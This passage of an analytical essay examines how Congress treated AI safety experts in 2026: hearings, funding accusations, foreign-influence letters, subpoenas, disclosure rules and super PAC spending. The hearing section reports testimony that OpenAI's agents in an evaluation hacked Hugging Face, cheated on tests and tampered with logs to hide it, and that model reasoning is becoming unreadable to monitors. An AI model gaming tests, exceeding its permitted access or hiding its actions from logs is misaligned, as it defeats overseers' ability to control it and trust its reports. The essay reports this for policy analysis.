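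A week later Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, testified at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on innovation and "American Dominance". She said the AI industry endangers the economy whether or not there is an AI bubble, according to the institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The foundations that fund AI Now are not the donors who dominate work on extinction risk, and critics of "doomers" seldom mention them. The Democrats' account, the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), gives most prominence to Senator Elizabeth Warren's warnings about advanced chips reaching China and to a call for the committee to take up an existing bill on the subject. Members often come to a hearing with a bill in mind and use the witnesses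 to argue for it.

### The hearing of 30 September 2026

Hawley's hearing on "Rogue AI" was the best test so far of whether accusations against safety advocates come up when they testify. It took place three weeks after Coxon's resignation, during the administration's campaign against effective altruism, which critics told Forlini was a distraction from growing public concern. Nine days before the hearing, the Foundation for Freedom Online had attacked METR by name. Any senator's aide could have found these accusations in a few minutes.

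The hearing was about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses, starting with Chris Painter, METR's president. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception and received a start-up grant from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research ends badly. The other two were Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that sells cybersecurity to utilities and factories.

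Three of the five witnesses came from AI safety nonprofits. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, their combined testimony would carry the weight of 1.5 independent witnesses. Gaudette's firm also stands to gain from alarm, because utilities are more likely to buy protection when they are worried.

#### What the witnesses told the senators

Painter mostly described what had happened. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that, according to Painter's testimony, OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. They had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter's written statement, *Chris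 Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), opens by stressing that policymakers need factual information about what people have observed.

OpenAI holds the logs and could have corrected any of those numbers, so a donor's influence on METR matters little to whether the numbers are right. But nobody can check a forecast in advance. Hobbhahn thought that frontier laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, and Kokotajlo put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. A senator could reasonably have asked who funds these forecasters and how their earlier forecasts turned out.

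Gaudette's testimony was more reassuring than one might expect given his employer's business. He told the senators that AI is making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, but not necessarily creating new kinds of attack. His example was a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an AI system guided an attacker toward the control network and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

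#### Whether anyone raised the money

Three detailed press accounts, Liu's, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) and LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, report no questions about who funds METR, Apollo or the AI Futures Project, and no mention of effective altruism by a senator. No official transcript seems to have appeared yet, and the Senate often takes months to print one. All three reporters could have missed a brief criticism, but an extended attack on the witnesses' donors would probably have made at least one of the stories, since donors were in the news that week.

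Senators did talk about motive. Hawley aimed at the companies, whose leaders had visited the White House the day before:

- they say their product is out of control and then deny responsibility for it, he said;
- they ask for an exemption from antitrust law;
- they say they would love regulation, "except that they want to write all the regulations".

Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

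Hawley thus accepted the charge that companies want to write their own rules, and he treated the nonprofits' testimony as a reason to act against the companies. His position did not depend on the most extreme forecasts. LaCasse reports that he was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks that had already taken place.

#### How the other Republicans responded

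The other Republicans whom reporters quoted accepted much of what they heard and worried about China. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about the technology, praised its uses in policing and the military, and said that China would not pause if America did. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, asked about fraud, harm to children, industry transparency and incident reporting.

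None of these responses depends on the witnesses being wrong or bought. Ernst could have believed everything Painter said and still opposed a slowdown. In Austen-Smith's terms, the testimony may have informed her without influencing her vote. Moody's interest in transparency and incident reporting overlaps with Kokotajlo's first recommendation, that Congress require far more disclosure from AI companies.

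The China argument also had support in both parties. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" if China did not impose similar limits. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, disagreed with those in both parties who were worried about China. He doubted that a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents run loose. Gallego may be right about agents inside China, but its government could still develop military AI as fast as it can, so he answered only part of Ernst's point.

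In Gallego's other exchange, according to Liu, he asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems talked in ways that people could not reliably follow. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered, explaining that the year before, researchers had already seen reasoning in an OpenAI model that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. He said they had no reliable technical solution. The admission was awkward because his organisation tests models partly by reading that reasoning.

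#### Kokotajlo's test for capture

Only one witness is known to have mentioned regulatory capture, and he brought it up unprompted. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that Amodei, Altman and Musk had agreed on the need to slow frontier AI development but had not meaningfully done so. He argued that if the companies really slow down, outsiders will know that it is not capture or "safetywashing", because the trend towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI will bend downwards.

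He cited estimates that both companies spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested reducing that to, for example, 10%. The share left for everything else, including products and safety work, would then rise from about 50% to 90%.

A slowdown in AI research does not by itself rule out capture, because companies that form a cartel also slow down together, which was Hawley's objection to an antitrust exemption. Prices should distinguish the two cases. A cartel restricts sales and raises prices, whereas Kokotajlo expects the computing power freed by a slowdown to lower them. A committee that adopted his test would therefore have to monitor both prices and research. It would need the companies' internal figures for either, which makes disclosure the more urgent of his two requests.

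Kokotajlo applied the test to the companies and not to himself, though his own history helps him. He told the senators that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later gave up its claim to such equity. An accuser can still point out that he now runs an organisation whose donors presumably value his warnings, but few witnesses in these hearings have risked as much money for their beliefs.

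#### Why nobody attacked the witnesses

Several explanations fit the silence. Hawley had invited the panel, and Republicans may not have wanted to embarrass a Republican chair's guests. The public campaign was directed mostly at Anthropic and its supposed allies, while these witnesses were describing a failure at OpenAI. Members who thought the whole subject a hoax had little reason to come. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described Republicans in the corridors that month scoffing at a money grab, but their suspicion was largely of big AI companies and doesn't easily extend to a nonprofit that has just exposed one. OpenAI had also admitted the breach, so there was little to gain from attacking the people who described it.

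Only some of these explanations imply that the accusation persuaded no one. If senators kept quiet out of courtesy to Hawley, they may still have discounted the testimony.

### Where the testimony went

Senators had METR's findings well before its president testified. METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. On 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman, calling METR and Redwood Research "independent auditing organizations" and demanding to know whether OpenAI had restricted their access. He cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and limited the data to one week of the operation.

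Blumenthal used "independent" to mean independent of OpenAI. His letter does not mention Redwood's grant from Coefficient Giving, which Stan had reported five days earlier, and it isn't clear that it needed to. Blumenthal was asking about missing logs, and a funder's preferences have no bearing on whether OpenAI withheld them. The funding would matter more to the letter's further claim that the incident showed the need for mandatory independent audits under a bill he sponsors, because organisations like METR and Redwood would be natural candidates to do them.

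The letter is an example of expert knowledge entering official use. One of Blumenthal's questions asks about "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", features of OpenAI's newest model that make its reasoning harder to follow. Few senators would know those terms without expert help. The letter attributes the warning behind the question to safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for its own investigation.

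Hawley wrote to Altman at about the same time. His letter asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CyberScoop reported that he faulted OpenAI for giving the outside auditors too little information, which left them with "limited visibility" into the attack. A Democrat and a Republican had therefore both relied on METR's work within about two weeks of its publication. The accusation against METR came on 21 September, and Painter testified on 30 September. Hawley may have chosen his witnesses before the accusation, but he did not withdraw the invitation. This is about the closest the record comes to directly showing an accusation fail to keep an expert out.

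#### Sanders's private briefing

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, arranged a one-hour briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The listed speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, with nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) contrasted this with the Senate's 2023 AI Insight Forums, where executives had explained what rules they could accept. It described the three speakers as having "no direct stake" in how Congress writes the rules.

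That description is accurate about company shares but otherwise too generous. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute campaigns for particular rules. Cotra, whom The Next Web calls an independent researcher, investigated the Hugging Face breach and previously worked for years at Open Philanthropy. Hinton, who no longer works for Google, is the hardest of the three to connect to anyone's money. A senator who wanted a range of views would have needed another meeting. The briefing was private, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone asked the speakers about their backers.

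#### Bills and stalled talks

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a liability bill straight after the hearing. The bill would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Despite the timing, the bill's content suggests that the testimony did not influence it, and Hawley had announced the bill the day before the witnesses spoke. As he described it, companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. For serious injuries and deaths, Ohm recommended strict liability, a tougher standard under which a victim need not prove recklessness. Hobbhahn wanted independent researchers to have employee-level access throughout a model's development, and Kokotajlo wanted less computing power spent on automating research. Neither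 proposal is in the bill as reported.

The bill resembles what Hawley proposed in May 2023, when he responded to Altman's call for an agency by suggesting lawsuits. He has distrusted both agencies and AI companies throughout. The 2026 witnesses gave him a vivid example to support a remedy he had already proposed.

Blumenthal used the hearing to promote the other bill, a year-old proposal that he and Hawley sponsor together. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. The bill therefore covers some of what critics of extinction talk care about.

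House members had acted even earlier, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. A group of lawmakers proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, and six members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits by accredited auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). OpenAI's admission prompted these proposals after three years of expert warnings had not produced a federal law.

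The bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee were the most likely route to a bill. In mid-September, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive participant, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. By 29 September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) quoted Cruz as frustrated that the parties had not agreed on a bill, so any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat negotiating with him, confirmed that there would be no action before then.

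Suspicion of capture may have mattered more in these talks than at any hearing. The fear of self-policing is a milder form of the capture charge, and it concerned the text of a bill rather than the truth of a warning. Members could agree that the danger was real and still refuse a law that they thought OpenAI liked too much. The fear may have delayed the talks, but this is an inference. The approaching election and the usual disagreement between Cruz and Klobuchar over regulation might have delayed them anyway.

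While the Senate waited, the White House secured safety commitments from company leaders, who signed them on 29 September at a closed meeting with Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, said the next day that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

### What the records cannot show

Hearing records contain nothing about the people a committee left out. Cruz would probably have called only companies and the White House in 2025 even if nobody had accused a safety group of anything.

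Counting witnesses wouldn't settle whether accusations keep people from testifying. Suppose that 30% of AI hearings before the campaign of September 2026 included a witness from a group that the large safety donors fund, and that the accusations cut this to 20%. A researcher would need about 290 hearings before the campaign and 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Congress holds far fewer AI hearings than that, and its agenda would change over the time needed to hold that many.

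The absence of reported questions about grants is also weak evidence. Witnesses whose institutions had taken Open Philanthropy's money appeared at four of the nine hearings (June and July 2023, September 2024 and September 2026). If members raised such grants at half of all hearings with such witnesses, the chance of none in four would be only 6%. If they raised them at 30%, the chance would be 24%, and at 10% it would be 66%. Attacks on grantees therefore appear not to be routine at these hearings, but they could happen occasionally without showing up in a sample this small.

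Members who don't mention capture at a hearing may still discount testimony because of it. A senator who thinks that METR belongs to a billionaire's network can skip the hearing, spend five minutes on China or tell an aide to ignore the written statement, and the transcript would not show why. The December 2023 letter about NIST shows that members who listen politely may have a low opinion of the field.

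Members also ask questions for an audience. Kennedy's exchange with Altman made good television, as did Krishnamoorthi's clip from *The Matrix*, and Hawley gave his triple "no" to the companies where reporters were sure to quote it. These remarks show what the politicians wanted the public to hear, and their real views might be stronger or weaker.

Lawmakers sometimes sound different on less public occasions. On 16 April 2026 a congressional subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Min's office, members of both parties ended up airing their anxieties. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might reach a "moral" conclusion and stop American forces from using lethal force. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried about federal workers feeding sensitive data to chatbots.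 Reporters evidently knew about the meeting, so the members may have been performing a little there too.

When OpenAI explained Altman's absence, it described dozens of meetings with members in a few weeks. That is far more contact than any witness gets in an afternoon, and the lack of public transcripts for these meetings is the largest gap in the hearing records. Safety groups hold such meetings too. Committees' written questions to witnesses, which appear in the printed record months later, partly fill the gap because members and their staff send them with no camera in the room. Once the Senate prints the questions sent after the September 2026 accusations, readers can compare those sent to Painter with those sent to Ohm, whose funding nobody had attacked, for signs that the accusations changed how senators treated METR.

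## Official inquiries and campaign money

Members of Congress who are suspicious of an expert's funding can ask about it at a hearing, but they can also write to the agency that pays the expert, ask the Justice Department or the tax authorities to investigate, or demand records. These letters are easier to judge than remarks at hearings, because the writer has to name a fault and outsiders can sometimes see what the recipient did next.

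### The letter about RAND

Six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, signed the 14 December 2023 letter to NIST. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Rep. Foushee's office, 2023) lists them as Frank Lucas, Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens, Mike Collins, Valerie Foushee and Jay Obernolte.

Part of their complaint was about procedure. On 2 November NIST staff told committee staff that the agency planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, apparently with no competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. Lucas's spokesperson gave these dates to Politico, which reported the dispute in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

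The members also wrote that outside groups in the field "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims", and that researchers disagreed even about definitions. A footnote cited a RAND report on biosecurity as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

The letter did not name the two groups. An AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company, both anonymous, told Politico that one was RAND. They also said the committee was worried partly about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy, which had given it more than $15 million that year. Lucas's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved, and Lofgren's declined to comment.

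Anonymous sources therefore brought the donor into the story, and one of them worked for a company with its own interest in how NIST tests AI. The sources may have been right about what members and staff said privately, but the complaint the members signed doesn't depend on that, because RAND's report would have lacked peer review no matter who had paid for it. Rumman Chowdhury, who had testified beside RAND's chief executive that June, told Politico that Congress was starting to see "how much measurement matters".

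NIST told Politico that it was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made". Five days after the letter, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on evaluating AI models. According to a news story reposted by AIPressRoom, it was unclear whether this request was a response to the letter. In September 2024 NIST (2024) announced a grant to Carnegie Mellon University for an AI measurement centre through a regular research grant programme. The members had wanted NIST to award grants in this sort of way, but it might have done so without the letter. Neither step shows that RAND lost money, since NIST never confirmed that it had planned to fund RAND.

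At least one signer of the 2023 letter, Obernolte, continued to rely on outside experts. His FRONTIER Act of 2026 would set standards for outside evaluators of frontier models, which is close to what the letter asked of NIST's grantees.

### The British institute and the foreign agents law

On 21 November 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). GovAI is a British nonprofit that studies how governments should handle advanced AI. FARA requires people who do political work for foreign principals to register and disclose it.

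The two relevant conditions are that the organisation does political work in the United States and that it does so for a foreign principal that directs it or supplies much of its money. Cruz had good evidence of the political work. GovAI had commented on federal AI policy, its staff had met policymakers in Washington, and a draft NIST guide cited its research several times. It had also spoken at one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, but senators organised those to get advice, so Cruz was treating help the Senate had sought as a reason for suspicion.

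Cruz's evidence of foreign control was weaker. He noted that GovAI's leaders lived in Britain, that its American branch was a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office, and that it collaborated on research with the British government's AI Safety Institute. *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), by the law firm Wiley, describes this as an argument that foreigners control the American branch. On that reading, the foreign principal is roughly GovAI itself. Working for the British government would be more serious, but joint research isn't the same as taking orders, and Cruz offered no evidence that British officials had directed or paid for the lobbying. GovAI had received grants from Open Philanthropy, an American funder that his letter never mentions.

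Cruz also described GovAI as "seemingly" focused on left-wing social policy, because its website listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Much of the rest of the letter concerned European rules on online speech. Cruz said little about the safety frameworks of frontier developers, the subject of the conference that prompted the letter.

In FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, GovAI said it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, but it did not answer the legal argument. Cruz had asked for documents by 12 December, and the Justice Department made no immediate comment. There is no public sign that the department ever sent any, or that GovAI registered.

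The change of administration may explain part of this. In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage. A year later Weissman (2026), of the consumer group Public Citizen, told the House Ways and Means Committee that the administration was "systematically dismantling" the government's defences against foreign influence. But Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee from January 2025, could have demanded GovAI's records himself, and he doesn't seem to have done so publicly. He may have lost interest once the Biden administration's AI policies, his larger target, were gone.

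### The foreign-influence letters of 2026

In 2026 Republicans sent a series of letters about foreign influence on the AI debate. The table combines letters from Cotton (2026) and Rep. Gooden's office (2026) with committee letters described in *Congressional Investigations*, a tracker kept by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL).

| Date | Senders | Recipients | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
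| 4 June | House Energy and Commerce Committee | FBI director, co-chairs of the president's science council | Nonprofits with foreign money that oppose data centres |
| 10 June | Senator Tom Cotton | Acting attorney general | Groups funded by Neville Roy Singham; a panel held by Bernie Sanders |
| 21 July | Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans | Acting attorney general | Singham's groups; the Party for Socialism and Liberation |
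| 10 September | House Science Committee | Sierra Club, 350.org, two other groups, the National Science Foundation | The groups' foreign funders |
| 23 September | House Ways and Means and China committees | Internal Revenue Service | Tax-exempt groups allegedly linked to the Chinese Communist Party |

Singham is an American businessman who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing organisations. The New York Times reported in 2023 that his network echoes Chinese government positions. Neither Cotton nor Gooden's group named a philanthropically funded AI safety organisation, and ICNL's summaries of the committee letters mention none. The exception is GovAI, in 2024. Jason Smith and John Moolenaar sent the last letter at the height of the administration's attacks on effective altruism, but it was about data centres. Nomani and Mizell (2026) covered it for Fox News in *China ‘throwing gasoline on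 the fire’ in AI data centers race*.

The main source for the letters is the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute promotes American computing infrastructure, so it has an interest in data centres. The report's evidence is uneven. It documents publicly available articles in Chinese state media that attack American data centres. It also reports that foreign billionaires' charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy, but that sum covers every cause the charities support. By the report's own count, $39 million, or about 2% of the total, went to 12 organisations that oppose data centres, and those organisations do other work too.

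The report also traces a grant of $1.255 million from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss's foundation to the charitable arm of a financial reform group. The group was one of more than 230 organizations that signed a letter calling for a moratorium on new data centres. Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill with similar demands 107 days later. The institute takes the speed as a sign of coordination, but legislators often turn an ally's letter into a bill, and three and a half months is not unusually fast.

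The letters and the report also rely on each other. The institute cited four House inquiries as documentation for its findings. Cotton then cited the institute's report and added that Congress was already reviewing several of the matters in it. In September the Science Committee relied on the institute's report and on two of its sources, reports from Americans for Public Trust and the American Energy Institute. The three reports together therefore provide little more evidence than one would. In 2023, under an earlier chair, the same committee had complained that AI safety research was self-referential.

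One source and one recipient also have a stake. Gooden's group cited an OpenAI report on Chinese influence operations, published on the day Cotton wrote. OpenAI needs data centres, and members can't easily check claims based on its own records. The Energy and Commerce Committee asked for a briefing from the science council co-chaired by David Sacks, who was already one of the most prominent accusers in the debate.

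Cotton came closest to the subject of expert testimony when he objected that two of the four speakers at Sanders's panel on "the existential threat of AI", held in the Capitol on 29 April, were affiliated with the Chinese government. Nobody had hidden these affiliations. One of the two speakers, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, is a counsellor to China's State Council, and he told the audience that the idea of an AI race between the United States and China was inaccurate. Listeners had good reason to discount that claim, since China would gain if Americans believed it, but less reason to discount a technical account of how an AI system might fail.

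The institute also criticised the AI Now Institute, describing AI Now's toolkit for opposing data centres as part of the campaign's "intellectual layer", though it called that layer domestic. Twenty-four days later, AI Now's Sarah Myers West testified to a Senate committee with a Republican chair. The report did not keep her from testifying, but the committee may have chosen its witnesses before many people had read it.

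The main safety donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, are American, so they are a poor fit for a foreign-influence inquiry. But Jaan Tallinn, another safety donor, is Estonian, and Vitalik Buterin, also a donor, is a Canadian born in Russia. None of these letters mentions either man. Anyone who objects to Wyss's grants simply because he is a foreign billionaire should also object to theirs. A group that takes a foreign gift has to register under FARA only if it also does political work for the donor or in the donor's interests.

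### How climate groups have fared

Congress has gone further in its inquiries into climate groups. Between late March and mid-October 2026, ICNL tagged twelve congressional actions as environmental, and only three of them concerned AI infrastructure. Committees wrote to funders, groups that bring lawsuits, and scientific advisers.

In September the House Oversight Committee asked Bloomberg Philanthropies for records of its environmental grants, suggesting that climate activists might be "knowingly or unknowingly acting as agents of the CCP". The word "unknowingly" makes the charge impossible to disprove, because activists could disclose every grant and still be accused of serving China without realising it. Three days later the Judiciary Committee asked ClientEarth USA about money from its British parent. Cruz had made a similar complaint about GovAI's American branch.

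The letters to the National Academies are more relevant to testimony. In April the Science Committee complained that members of a panel on human causes of climate change had ties to nonprofits that support climate lawsuits. It asked about the Academies' conflict-of-interest rules and recommended stricter ones. In August the Oversight Committee demanded all documents about a quick review of greenhouse gases, which the Academies had published while the government was trying to undo a finding about the dangers of those gases. The Science Committee's question about who was on the panel was fair. But the August demand covers the drafts and emails behind the science, and scientists who expect members of Congress to read their emails may decline the next invitation.

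Nothing comparable seems to have happened to METR, CSET or the Center for AI Safety. Party politics probably explains the difference more than funding does, since climate groups also rely on a few large foundations. Republican chairs rarely want climate scientists' advice, whereas Hawley and Obernolte have used the work of AI safety experts to argue for their own bills. If AI regulation comes to divide the parties as climate policy does, safety groups will probably receive similar letters.

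### Inquiries involving the companies

On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) opened an inquiry into Sam Altman's investments. Its chair, James Comer, cited press reports that Altman had proposed OpenAI put about $500 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had personally invested $375 million in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. If Altman's stake was still worth $375 million before the deal, it would have risen to over $2 billion on paper. Comer requested a briefing and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, both by 22 May. Six Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate similar allegations, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

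Both inquiries concern donors and investors. Comer wanted to know whether OpenAI's charitable money was inflating the value of other companies, and he did not ask whether Altman's holdings had affected his advice to Congress. Still, the inquiries cover Altman's stakes in other companies, which Kennedy's May 2023 question about his pay did not. A chief executive who advises Congress on data centres and owns part of a power company has a financial interest in that advice, even if he owns no shares in his own company.

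That same month Elon Musk lost a lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to UNB, the Bangladeshi news agency, the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley raised concerns at the trial about Altman's truthfulness. Their testimony matters more to a committee than Helion does, because it bears on everything Altman tells members. He might fairly answer that both sat on the board that dismissed him.

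OpenAI had used the same lawsuit to investigate its critics. By October 2025 it had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin of Encode with a subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin wrote that it demanded all his private communications about SB 53, which Encode was supporting, in a thread reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes another process server knocking at the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project.

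OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were behind its critics. He added that using a sheriff was standard procedure.

Kwon's question was reasonable, because Musk owns a rival AI company and a group he secretly funded would have a serious conflict of interest. The Future of Life Institute, which Field lists among the recipients, had taken $10 million from Musk in 2015. But Calvin said Musk had no role in Encode, and OpenAI could have checked this by asking for donation records. Demanding every message about a bill goes far beyond finding out who funded the group. It also discourages legislators and their staff from writing frankly to an advocate, because the company the bill would regulate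 might read the exchange.

In another part of the case, a magistrate judge ruled in August 2025 that OpenAI would have to wait before seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Calvin kept quiet about the subpoena until the governor had signed SB 53, to avoid distracting from the bill. Most legislators therefore voted without hearing the charge that Musk was behind it or Calvin's complaint of intimidation.

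### What witnesses must disclose

Congress could get some of this information much more easily by asking every witness for it. The House's "Truth in Testimony" form works better for some witnesses than for others.

| Witness | What the House form brings out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Think-tank researcher with federal contracts and a foundation grant | The contracts | The grant |
| Researcher at a foreign institute | Payments from foreign governments | Grants from American foundations |
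| Professor who consults for an AI company | Federal research grants | The consulting fees |
| Director of an AI company | The directorship | The company's lobbying and campaign gifts |

For a RAND witness, the form discloses federal money but omits the Open Philanthropy grants, which are the funding people argue about.

The Senate has no equivalent chamber-wide rule. Its standing rules require witnesses to submit written testimony at least a day in advance, and committees can ask for more. No Senate-wide rule therefore required the witnesses at Hawley's September 2026 hearing to list their donors, or company executives at Cruz's hearings to list their investments.

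One remedy would be to require witnesses to name any source that provides more than, say, 10% of their organisation's budget. That rule would cover CSET, which got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy. It would probably miss RAND, whose yearly revenue is several hundred million dollars, even though Open Philanthropy's grants paid for RAND's work on the subject its experts testified about. Requiring witnesses to say who paid for the work they are about to describe would cover both organisations, along with the consulting professor.

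The main objection to making witnesses disclose their donors is that it exposes the donors to harassment. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, because it burdened freedom of association. A rule for witnesses would be narrower, since nobody has to accept an invitation to testify. But some small groups might decline in order to protect a donor, and the committee would lose their advice.

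Disclosure would also weaken some accusations. If a witness has already listed a grant on a form, a critic who claims to expose it adds only an opinion about it.

### Campaign money

Until recently, safety advocates accused of buying influence could reply that most of their organisations were charities, which tax law bars from taking part in election campaigns. Many of the groups whose experts testify are still charities. But by the 2026 elections, people on both sides of the debate were spending heavily through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

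Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Innovation Council Action, the group linked to Sacks, works on the same side. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded the Public First network to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026. Super PACs must report their donors, but nonprofits like Public First Action generally don't have to, so this gift is public because Anthropic announced it.

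Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, and was running in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. By February 2026 the super PAC had spent about $1.1 million on ads against him, and Public First's side had spent about $450,000 supporting him.

The advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts for immigration enforcement, and had little to do with AI rules. Bores replied that he had left over that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir, so he was helping to fund criticism of Bores for working at a company that had made Lonsdale rich. Voters who knew that might have discounted the attack, but few people look up who pays for an advertisement.

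One crowded primary can't show whether such spending works, because the candidates differed in many other ways. By October the industry's lead had narrowed, and Hashim and Irwin described Leading the Future as stumbling while pro-safety committees gained ground.

#### When both sides have a paymaster

Spending by both sides makes it harder for either to gain from accusing the other. The legislator in the earlier example, who thinks there is a 20% chance that a risk is serious, hears a warning from a safety expert and reassurance from an industry expert. If both experts are honest and equally accurate, their testimony cancels out and the legislator's estimate stays at 20%.

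Now suppose an accusation convinces the legislator that there is a 50% chance the safety expert would warn regardless. Only the warning loses force, so the legislator's belief falls to about 9%. If a matching accusation then convinces the legislator that there is a 50% chance the industry expert would reassure regardless, belief returns to 20% and the industry loses what it gained from the first accusation.

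| What the two experts say | Neither under suspicion | Only the safety expert under suspicion | Both under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety expert warns, industry expert reassures | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| Both warn | 80% | 60% | 60% |

The second row shows that if both experts warn, the legislator's belief rises to 60% even when both are under suspicion, because the industry expert had a reason to reassure and warned instead. The figures assume that the experts' errors are unrelated and that the industry expert gains nothing by warning. Sacks would dispute the second assumption for Anthropic, so a warning from a company that opposes regulation is more persuasive than one from Amodei.

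Some legislators may conclude from competing accusations that everyone is bought and stop listening to experts, rather than treating the accusations as canceling out. That would benefit whichever side prefers the current law, which in Congress is usually the side that wants no new rules.

#### When the accusation reaches the legislator

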